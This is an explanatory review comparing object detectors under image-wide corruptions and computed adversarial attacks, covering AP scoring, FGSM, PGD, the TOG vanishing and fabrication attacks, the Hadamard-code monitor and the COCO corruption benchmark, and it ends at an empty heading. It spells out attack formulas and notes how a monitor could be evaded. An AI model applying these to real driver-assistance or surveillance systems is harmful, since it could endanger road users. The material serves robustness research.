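# Object detectors under image-wide disturbances and under targeted adversarial attacks

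## How detectors are scored and how images are disturbed

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image and gives each one a rectangular box, a class label such as "bus" or "dog", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and inspection lines use detectors, often on images that are darker, grainier or foggier than those they were trained on.

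Researchers study detector failures in two ways. Some disturb the whole image in ways that don't depend on the detector, such as darkening it or adding noise. In benchmarks, they call these changes corruptions and usually grade them by severity. Others compute a change to make the detector fail, which is called an adversarial attack. This change can be too faint for a person to notice. Comparing the two requires a common score for detectors and a common measure of how much an image has changed.

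### From candidate boxes to detections

A detector generates far more boxes than it outputs. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each box as two coordinates, a height, a width and a class label. Many models add a probability for every class and an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. The detector first discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the next most confident box.

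Detectors differ in how they produce candidates. Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage detector, first uses a region proposal network to find regions likely to contain an object, then refines and classifies each region in a second stage. One-stage detectors such as SSD and the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series predict boxes and labels in a single pass, usually for speed. Many models of both kinds start from anchors, which are template boxes of various shapes that the network shifts and rescales. Some newer YOLO versions don't use anchors. DETR, the detection transformer, also works in one pass but uses the transformer architecture best known from language models. During training, a matching procedure pairs each true object with a single prediction, so DETR learns to avoid duplicates and doesn't need non-maximum suppression.

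These differences matter for attacks because a detector's weak point may be a component that other detectors lack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the region proposal network, which YOLOv3 does not have, and others that overload non-maximum suppression, which DETR does not use. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage ones. They suggest this is partly because each internal feature of Faster R-CNN depends on a smaller part of the image than in YOLOv4, so a local change affects fewer features.

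### Box overlap and average precision

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They measure agreement by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to one side scores 80/120, or about 0.67. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its intersection over union with a true object's box reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.50. Only one detection per object can count as correct.

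Suppose an image shows three cars and a detector returns three boxes, two on cars and one on a hedge, and misses the third car. The scoring procedure ranks the boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each step it records the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far).

| Confidence | Box sits on | Overlap | Correct at 0.50 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
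|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | first car | 0.88 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | hedge | 0 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | second car | 0.62 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The usual convention uses, at each recall, the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one. Here precision is 1 over the first third of the recall axis, 2/3 over the next third, and 0 over the last third because the detector missed one car. The area is 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, so AP is 55.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

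A stricter overlap threshold lowers the score. Above 0.62 the second car no longer counts and AP drops to 33.3; above 0.88 AP drops to 0. The COCO benchmark introduced a version of AP that averages over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which gives 33.3 for the three cars. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) also uses this version. Papers on attacks generally use only the 0.50 threshold, according to Winter and colleagues, so one paper could report 55.6 and another 33.3 for the same boxes. On real datasets, the procedure pools the boxes from all images, computes AP for each class and averages over the classes. The result is sometimes called mean average precision, or mAP.

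AP depends on the ranking of the boxes, not on their confidence values. If a darker image halved all three confidences, AP would stay at 55.6, but a vehicle that acted only on detections above 0.50 would respond to none of the cars. The effect of a false box also depends on its rank. A false box with confidence 0.99 would cut AP at the 0.50 overlap threshold from 55.6 to 33.3, while one with confidence 0.30 would leave it unchanged.

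### Disturbances that ignore the detector

A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). Let x stand for all these values together and x′ for the changed image. Darkening multiplies every value by the same factor k, between 0 and 1:

x′ = k · x

With k = 0.5, a value of 200 becomes 100 and a value of 20 becomes 10. Differences between neighbouring pixels halve too, and rounding to whole levels removes some faint detail in the shadows. A photograph actually taken in the dark is also noisier, because the sensor catches little light.

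Gaussian noise adds a random number to every value:

x′ = clip(x + n), with n drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The clip function sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 255 to 255. Most values move a little and a few move a lot: at σ = 8, about one in twenty moves by more than 16 levels. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels alone and destroys the rest:

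x′ = 0 or 255 with probability p, and x′ = x otherwise

The detector appears in none of these formulas. A researcher could prepare the disturbed images before the detector existed.

### Attacks that use the detector's gradient

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the correct answer y. An attacker can keep the model fixed and adjust the image to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

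x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The method uses only this direction and moves every value by the same amount, ε. With ε = 8, a value of 120 becomes 112 or 128.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps can do so much harm. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and let m be the average magnitude of the weights. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and if all weights have equal magnitude, their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, so changes matched to the weights would move the output roughly a thousand times as far as random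 ones.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They also tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a classifier, FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel moved by a quarter of the full range, a visible change that still left the digits easy for people to read.

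Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the size of one step, and the projection Π brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used an earlier version, with 20 steps of one level each for ε = 16. The paper's one-step attack halved an image classifier's accuracy at the smallest ε tested, but accuracy then barely fell further until ε passed 32. The repeated version lowered accuracy more for ε below 48, with finer changes to the image. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points near each image and found that the runs ended at similar losses.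 They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though their evidence came from classifiers of small images.

Readers can therefore tell little about the strength of a PGD attack without knowing the number of steps. Görnhardt and colleagues run 10 steps of ε/4 each. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on hardening the SSD detector, uses 40 steps so that the attack would use up its budget on every model.

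Both methods need the gradient, which depends on the detector's internal parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have them and can at most submit images and observe the detections, or compute the change on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target detector. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

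### How large a change is

Two measures of perturbation size recur in this literature. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared change across all colour values. Görnhardt and colleagues define strength by the root mean square so that noise and attacks of equal strength disturb the image signal equally.

FGSM applies the same strength everywhere, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes, so the largest change and the root mean square are equal except where values are clipped at 0 and 255. They differ widely for salt-and-pepper noise. If the noise affects 1% of the pixels in a uniformly mid-grey image, the largest change is 128 levels and the root mean square is about 13. Darkening the same image by half moves every value by 64 levels, eight times as far as an attack with ε = 8, yet a person would still recognise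 everything in a photograph dimmed that much. Matching disturbances by size is therefore a fair way to compare noise with attacks, but a poor way to compare darkening with either.

Published values of ε are also not always directly comparable. Some authors scale images from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels is reported as 0.031. Winter and colleagues found that ε limits the total change in one attack but only the change per step in another. A third attack, run with ε = 5, produced a maximum change of 7. They also doubt that the largest change per pixel reflects what people notice, and prefer measures closer to human perception.

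### Two sources of confusion

An image change is an adversarial attack if someone computed or chose it to defeat a detector, regardless of how much of the image it covers. Disturbances such as fog cover the whole image, and so do most digital attacks, though some attacks, such as printed patches, keep to one region. FGSM, for example, "shifts all pixels simultaneously" (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016). Gaussian noise stays the same when the detector is replaced, whereas an attacker would have to recompute the perturbation or rely on the old one transferring to the new detector. A universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, is still adversarial because the attacker fitted it to a detector. A brightness change is also adversarial if an attacker picks it because it makes the detector fail.

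The word "targeted" causes trouble of its own. In its narrow sense the attacker picks the wrong label that the model should output. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the matching form of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen label t instead of raising it for the true one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Kurakin and colleagues used a repeated version that aimed for the label the classifier rated least likely, so a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. Work on detectors often uses "targeted" more loosely. *LipSSD* applies it to attacks that make a detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there, as well as to attacks that change labels. From here on, "targeted" means aimed at a detector, and an attack that aims for a particular wrong label is called "an attack toward a chosen wrong label".

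### How detectors fail

A classifier gives one answer per image, either right or wrong, but a detector can fail in several ways. An attacker can aim for each of these failures by changing what the loss compares. The TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient) attacks of 2020 cover the first three failures below, and Görnhardt and colleagues describe the attacks' objectives.

- The detector misses objects. A vanishing attack lowers the loss against an answer that contains no objects, which suppresses the detections.
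- It invents objects. A fabrication attack raises the loss against that same empty answer. Another attack, PhantomSponges, adds so many boxes that non-maximum suppression slows down and the detections arrive late.
- It finds an object but gives it the wrong label. The attack lowers the loss for a false label; Görnhardt's group used the class that the detector ranked second for each object. Such a mistake can hurt AP twice, as a miss in one class and a false detection in another.
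- It puts the box in the wrong place. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed candidates until they displace the good ones during non-maximum suppression. A small shift may go unnoticed at an overlap threshold of 0.50 and count as an error at 0.75.

TOG also has a version that raises the total loss without targeting a particular failure. Noise and fog are also untargeted and can produce any mixture of the four failures. AP merges these failures into one number, so Winter and colleagues add separate scores for location and for labels. Attack success rates are not an easy substitute, because each paper defines success for its own purpose. For example, one requires an overlap of 0.3 with the object, and another requires 0.5.

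With these scales, experiments can measure how much accuracy a detector loses to each kind of change at a given size. They can also test whether a detector that withstands one kind withstands the other, and how far both results hold outside the laboratory, with real cameras, weather and road signs.

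## Random noise and computed attacks of the same size

Görnhardt and colleagues compared noise and attacks on the same detector at the same strengths. They trained Faster R-CNN separately on Pascal VOC, which contains everyday photographs, and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. On clean test images, the detector reached an average precision (AP) of 40.4 on VOC and 32.3 on BDD100K, averaged over three training runs. They applied Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and four attacks at seven strengths from 0.25 to 16, and divided the AP on the disturbed images by the AP on the clean ones.

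On VOC, noise up to strength 2 did not reduce accuracy, while all four attacks lowered AP substantially by strength 2 and left it near zero from strength 4. Noise began to reduce accuracy at strength 4, with salt-and-pepper noise having a larger effect than Gaussian. Results on the driving scenes were similar. Attacks lowered AP further with each increase in strength, though fabrication lowered it a little less than the others. Noise had no effect until strength 4 and only a slight effect beyond it.

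### The four attacks

Chow, Liu and colleagues introduced these attacks in *TOG* (2020). Each step is a PGD step with a choice of sign:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ ± α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, O)))

L is the detector's training loss, which adds up its errors about whether objects are present, where they are and what they are. O is the list of objects that the loss takes as the right answer. The attacker chooses this list and decides whether to raise the loss (plus sign) or lower it (minus sign). Görnhardt's group used these combinations:

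| Attack | List of objects, O | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | the true objects | raised |
| Vanishing | no objects | lowered |
| Fabrication | no objects | raised |
| Mislabelling | the same objects with wrong labels | lowered |

The attack methods vary slightly between papers. In *TOG*, the fabrication attack raises the loss against the detector's own detections. In the same group's follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), the vanishing and fabrication attacks use only the part of the loss that concerns whether objects are present.

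The follow-up also gives exact scores for a Faster R-CNN on VOC. With no pixel value changed by more than about 8 levels, AP fell from 67.4 to 2.6 under the untargeted attack, 0.1 under vanishing, 1.2 under fabrication and 2.1 under mislabelling toward the second most likely class. Chow and colleagues also counted the boxes and found far fewer than normal under vanishing, far more under fabrication, and almost the normal number under mislabelling. A car that relied on this detector might drive into an obstacle under vanishing and brake for an object that isn't there under fabrication, yet AP is close to zero in both cases. The similar AP curves that Görnhardt's group found for all four attacks therefore don't show that the attacks had similar effects on the detector's output.

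### Whether equal strengths are equal

Görnhardt and colleagues must be giving strengths as levels on the 0 to 255 scale, because the pixel values in their images run from 0 to 1, where a change of 16 is impossible. They take their root-mean-square definition of strength from *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt, 2020). That paper sets salt-and-pepper pixels to 0 or 255, which supports this reading.

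The weakest attacks change no value by more than 0.25 levels, so saving the image in the usual whole numbers restores the original exactly. Results at this strength are informative about the detector, but they don't describe an attack that could be delivered as an ordinary image file. Attacks of strength 1 or more can survive the rounding.

Salt-and-pepper noise makes large changes to very few pixels. Setting a pixel to 0 or 255 with equal chance changes its values by at least 127.5 levels in root mean square, so the noise can alter at most about one pixel in 4,000 at strength 2 and 1.6% of pixels at strength 16. With so few pixels changed at strength 2, it is unsurprising that a detector trained on ordinary photographs still works.

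The attacks probably change the image by less than their nominal strength. Gaussian noise of strength 4 has a root mean square of 4 before clipping, whereas an iterated attack of strength 4 can change each colour value by at most 4. Each of the attack's 10 steps is a quarter of that limit. A colour value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there, but one whose gradient changes sign moves back and forth and may end close to where it started.

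Chow and colleagues' measurements allow an estimate of the shortfall. Their attacks followed almost the same schedule, with a ceiling of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 10 steps of 0.008. They report the Euclidean length of each change divided by the number of pixels. For Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels the value is 0.000058:

- length of the change: 0.000058 × 360,000 ≈ 20.9
- root mean square over 1,080,000 colour values: 20.9 / √1,080,000 ≈ 0.020

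That is about two-thirds of the ceiling, or 5 levels instead of 8. The same calculation gives 0.020 to 0.021 for the four other detectors attacked on VOC, at input sizes from 300 to 512 pixels, which suggests that this reading of the units is right. If Görnhardt's attacks behaved similarly, an attack of nominal strength 4 changed the image by about 2.6 levels, so the comparison favours the attacks less than it should.

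### How much stronger noise must be

FGSM avoids this problem because it takes a single full-strength step. Klingner and colleagues compared FGSM with Gaussian noise on semantic segmentation, a related task in which a network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The score is the average intersection over union between predicted and true regions. The table shows how much of its score on clean images one of their networks kept on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

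| Strength (levels) | Gaussian noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 61.4% | 31.9% |
| 16 | 28.0% | 14.5% |

The table also shows that noise must be stronger than FGSM to do the same damage, and that the ratio is largest when the change is small. Interpolating between the rows gives a noise strength of about 6 to match FGSM at strength 0.25, a ratio of more than 20. The ratio falls to about four for FGSM at strength 2 and to less than two at strength 8.

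Part of this decline occurs because FGSM takes only one step. In Görnhardt and colleagues' segmentation tests on Cityscapes, FGSM did the most damage up to strength 2, but PGD did the most from strength 4 onward. At strength 16, PGD reduced the score to 2.7% of its clean value.

### Why direction matters more than size

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about a single linear unit also applies to a detector's loss, with the gradient in place of the weights. Let g₁, g₂, …, g_N be the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the N colour values. If the image changes by r₁, r₂, …, r_N, the loss changes by approximately

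g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_N r_N

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical size of the sum is

ε · √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²)

or ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. With FGSM they all add up, and the sum is

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|)

If an image has only four values, with a gradient of 3, −1, 2 and 0, and the strength is 1, noise typically shifts the loss up or down by √14, or about 3.7, while the attack raises it by 6.

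The attack's advantage over noise is much larger for a 640 by 640 colour image, which has N = 1,228,800 values. Suppose the gradients follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Their average magnitude is then about 0.8s, so the attack shifts the loss by 0.8 · s · ε · N, while noise typically shifts it by s · ε · √N. The ratio is 0.8 · √N, or about 880. If all the gradients had the same magnitude, the advantage would be somewhat larger, at about a thousandfold. Under the normal assumption, an attack of strength 0.005 could match the typical effect of noise at strength 4.

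Real networks show nothing like a ratio of 880, and there are several likely reasons.

- The gradient is rarely spread evenly over the image. If only 1% of the values influenced the loss, the ratio would fall to about 88. A detector's score for a small, distant pedestrian may depend mainly on the pixels in and around the pedestrian.
- The formula ignores curvature. Noise of standard deviation ε also changes the loss on average by ε²/2 times the sum of its second derivatives, and this part doesn't cancel. It quadruples when the noise doubles, which would fit the pattern of noise that is harmless at strength 2 and damaging not far above it.
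- The gradient changes as the image moves, so an attack loses efficiency with distance. Iteration recovers some of this, but may also leave part of the permitted change unused.
- AP can't fall below zero. Once an attack has removed every correct detection, more strength makes no difference to the score, while noise can still catch up.

Nor does AP follow the loss smoothly, since it depends only on the ranking of the boxes.

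Chow and colleagues also trained a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, to make objects vanish, with the same ceiling of 0.031. It lowered the AP of a YOLOv3 detector on VOC from 83.4 to 14.2, while vanishing attacks computed separately for each image lowered it to 0.3. Much of the damage therefore comes from directions to which the detector is sensitive across many images, and random noise is very unlikely to align with them.

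### From an error rate to a distance

The same reasoning can start from a model's errors in noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that, given how often an image classifier fails in noise, we should expect small adversarial changes to exist. They acknowledge that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already made the underlying observation about linear models in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). Both papers concern classifiers rather than object detectors.

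Think of an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. Somewhere in this space is the boundary beyond which the classifier gives a wrong label. Assume that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the image. Gaussian noise moves the image in every dimension at once, but only the movement perpendicular to the boundary can carry it across. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds d, so

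d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, the boundary is 0.23 away.

The noise moves an image much further than the distance to the nearest error. Its typical length is σ√N, which is 5.5 for the small images of 3,072 values that Ford's group used as their example and 111 for a 640 by 640 colour image. In the larger image, the nearest error is nearly 500 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Noise with a root mean square of 25.5 levels causes an error once in a hundred tries, while a change of 0.05 levels in the right direction is enough to reach the boundary.

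Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts their errors. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which a classifier failed 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. The classifiers included ordinary ones, ones trained on noisy images and one trained on attacks, using the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets. For most images, the nearest error found was about as far away as the formula predicted. The formula was least accurate for the classifier trained on attacks, whose errors were further away than predicted.

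For individual images, the formula's prediction can be far from the distance at which an attack succeeds. With one photograph of a panda, a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class, and an attack targeting that label succeeded at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

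Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of these copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible. The five classifiers they examined were already close to this limit, so their errors could not be moved much farther away without also lowering the error rate in noise. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, though, and does not limit how far a clean image may be from an error.

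### Detectors with thousands of boxes

A detector makes a separate decision about each of thousands of candidate boxes, so it has no single boundary between right and wrong. One image can contain ten correct detections and two errors. The formula still applies to any single decision whose boundary is roughly flat, such as whether one candidate's confidence exceeds the threshold. Applying it is more complicated when an error depends on several decisions.

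Several candidates usually overlap an object, so the detector typically misses it only when several fail together. Suppose three candidates cover a car, each fails independently in 21.5% of noisy copies, and the detector misses the car only if all three fail. It then misses the car in 1% of copies, and the formula predicts an error at a distance of 2.33σ. The true distance is about 1.37σ, so an attack can succeed with a smaller change than the formula predicts.

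Inventing an object works the other way, since any one of many background candidates can cause the error. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with its boundary at 4σ in an independent direction. Noise then produces a false box in about 3% of copies, so the formula would predict a distance of 1.9σ, although the attacker has to cover 4σ.

These corrections go in opposite directions, but both are small compared with the length of the noise, about 1,100σ for a 640 by 640 image. The main conclusion therefore seems to hold for detectors as long as the individual boundaries are fairly flat, which remains an assumption. To test it, researchers would have to find the noise strength at which a detector misses each object 1% of the time, then the smallest attack that makes the same object vanish, as Ford's group did for whole images. An AP curve can't replace this test because it averages over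 all the objects.

An attack on AP must also make the detector fail on many objects with one change to the image. If ten objects depend on separate pixels, that change needs about √10, or 3.2, times the Euclidean length needed for one object. When the limit is on the change to each colour value, more objects don't require a higher limit, because the attacker can use the full allowance around every object at once. This may help explain how all four attacks reduced AP to nearly zero at only 4 levels.

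The formula also shows that a detector can do well in noise and still be vulnerable to a very small computed attack. Suppose that at strength 2 a detector loses a particular object in only one noisy copy in a million, too rarely for an ordinary test to reveal. If the boundary is flat, a change of size 4.75σ is still enough to reach the error, which averages less than a hundredth of a level over the image's 1,228,800 values.

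### Which images a monitor flags

Attacks do much more damage than noise of the same size, so they might also be easier to spot. Görnhardt and colleagues ran their comparison to test a monitor that examines the detector's output and flags suspicious images. Their detector outputs the bits of a Hadamard code instead of the usual one probability per class. Each class has its own string of bits, and any two strings differ in exactly half their positions. VOC's 20 classes plus background require a code of at least 32 bits.

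The spare bits allow a consistency check. Because the network predicts each bit separately, the bits may contradict each other, meaning that no mixture of classes would produce them. A decoder finds the nearest consistent set of class probabilities and records the size of the contradiction. A small additional network learns from clean images how much contradiction to expect at a given level of confidence, and the monitor scores each new image by how far it departs from that expectation. The code lowers the detector's AP on VOC slightly, from 41.0 to 40.4.

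Görnhardt's group evaluates the monitor by AuROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of disturbed images the monitor flags against the share of clean images it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect monitor reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

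| Disturbance | VOC, all strengths | BDD100K, all strengths | BDD100K, strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 93.9 | 78.6 | 98.4 |
| Fabrication | 94.7 | 83.0 | 98.8 |
| Mislabelling | 93.8 | 75.4 | 97.4 |
| Vanishing | 70.6 | 57.1 | 69.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.2 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 51.2 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

The 70.6% for vanishing on VOC overstates the monitor's performance. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean images cause a false alarm, it caught only 1.7% of the vanishing attacks, fewer than if it had flagged images at random. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance, because a camera taking 30 frames a second would trigger 1.5 false alarms every second. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that a vanishing attack makes the detector more confident that it sees background, which gives a monitor based on objects less information to use.

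They also point out that noise is hard to recognise at low strengths, where it does no harm. A monitor doesn't need to flag harmless noise, but this doesn't explain the results at higher strengths. On VOC, Gaussian noise lowers AP from strength 4 upwards, yet the monitor's AuROC stayed close to chance, at 50.1% at strength 4, 50.2% at 8 and 51.1% at 16. Salt-and-pepper noise became somewhat easier to recognise as it grew stronger.

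The monitor did much better in segmentation. On Cityscapes, a different version of it detected Gaussian noise with an AuROC of 61.4% at strength 4, 74.8% at 8 and 91.4% at 16, rising as the noise did more damage. The monitor may do better here because a segmentation network must label every pixel, including those it classifies with low confidence, whereas a detector that misses an object in noise may treat it as background, much as it does under a vanishing attack.

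Other monitors had different weaknesses. The method from *Feature Squeezing*, which compares the outputs for an image and for simplified copies of it, needs three times the computation. On VOC it was better at recognising vanishing attacks (83.5%) and salt-and-pepper noise (63.4%), but it scored 34.6% on Gaussian noise, which means it usually rated images with this noise as less suspicious than clean ones. On COCO, which has many more classes, the Hadamard monitor's overall AuROC was 64.2%, only slightly above the 62.5% from a simple check of the detector's highest class probability.

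The attacks in these tests targeted only the detector. Görnhardt and colleagues note that every operation in their decoder is differentiable, so an attacker who knew about the monitor could probably include the contradiction among the bits in the loss and reduce that contradiction while attacking the detector. Their figures therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the monitor or ignore it.

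### Where the link between noise and attacks breaks down

Ford and colleagues found that training a classifier on attacks generally made it better at handling noise, and that training on noise gave some protection against attacks. They suggest using noise to check claimed defences. Several published defences that only hid the gradient from attackers also failed to improve performance in noise, so a noise test could have exposed them early. Classifiers of handwritten digits were an exception, because training on attacks protected them against small perturbations without making them better at handling noise. Ford's group attributes this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

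The link is weaker for other image-wide disturbances. Under the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right 85.7% of the time, while one trained on attacks was right only 55.3% of the time. The ordinary classifier also did better in fog. The flat-boundary formula assumes noise that affects each colour value independently, while fog and low contrast change whole regions together.

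Small changes that nobody computed as an attack can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy if they have the wrong structure. Ford and colleagues took an ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images and tested it on photographs with severe Gaussian noise. It was right 57% of the time when they added the noise directly, but only 10% of the time on the published versions of the same noisy images, which had been JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets.

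## Fifteen corruptions at five severity levels

Görnhardt and colleagues' strongest noise had a root mean square of 16 levels. The standard corruption benchmark for detectors uses stronger noise than that even at its mildest setting. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, took fifteen corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classifiers and adapted them to images of any size. They applied them to test images from COCO, Pascal VOC and the street scenes of Cityscapes. The corruptions fall into four groups:

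- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (the graininess of low light) and impulse noise (pixels replaced by extreme values).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** reduced contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the fifteen corruptions has five severity levels, so every test image has 75 disturbed versions, which makes 375,000 for COCO's 5,000 validation images. Michaelis and colleagues ask researchers not to train on any of the fifteen, because the benchmark should measure how well a detector handles disturbances absent from its training data. They provide four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

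### The two scores

Let P(c, s) be a detector's average precision (AP) on images with corruption c at severity s. The mean performance under corruption, mPC, averages over the levels and then over the corruptions:

mPC = (1/15) · Σ over c of [(1/5) · Σ over s of P(c, s)]

The relative performance under corruption, rPC, is mPC divided by the AP on clean images. A Faster R-CNN with the common ResNet-50 backbone had a clean AP of 36.3 on COCO and an mPC of 18.2, so it kept about half its accuracy. The backbone of a detector turns the image into features, and the head uses them to produce boxes and labels.

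The same model kept 60% on Pascal VOC and 33% on Cityscapes. The VOC figure uses AP at an overlap of 0.50, while the other two use COCO's averaged AP, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

### Larger backbones

Michaelis and colleagues compared several detectors on COCO. The column of points lost is the clean AP minus the mPC.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
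|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

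Larger backbones raised rPC because the detectors started from a higher clean score and still lost about 18 points. The paper reports that the loss was nearly constant across backbones for every corruption except the blurs.

Improving the head helped less than improving the backbone. Cascade R-CNN and the smaller ResNeXt version of Faster R-CNN scored almost the same on clean images, but the Faster R-CNN model, which has the larger backbone, scored 2.2 points higher on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a head can't recover information the backbone failed to encode. Hybrid Task Cascade had the best scores, but it combined a stronger backbone, an improved head and additional training data, so its lead can't be credited to any one of them.

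### Training on stylised images

Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer to give their training images the textures of randomly chosen paintings while keeping the content and object boxes the same. In earlier work on classifiers, such training had made networks rely less on texture and more on shape. The group trained Faster R-CNN on the standard images alone, on the stylised images alone, and on both together.

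| Training images | VOC clean | VOC mPC | COCO clean | COCO mPC | Cityscapes clean | Cityscapes mPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Training on both sets raised mPC by 16% on VOC, 12% on COCO and 41% on Cityscapes, and lowered performance on clean images by at most 1.7 points. Stylising only the images used to pretrain the backbone gave smaller gains. In a separate comparison with an older version of Faster R-CNN, this pretraining raised mPC on COCO from 15.5 to at most 16.2.

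The benchmark ranks models by mPC because rPC can be misleading. On COCO, the detector trained only on stylised images had the highest rPC of the three, 65.6%, but the lowest mPC. It kept a large share of its clean accuracy because that accuracy was low to begin with.

### Results for a newer detector

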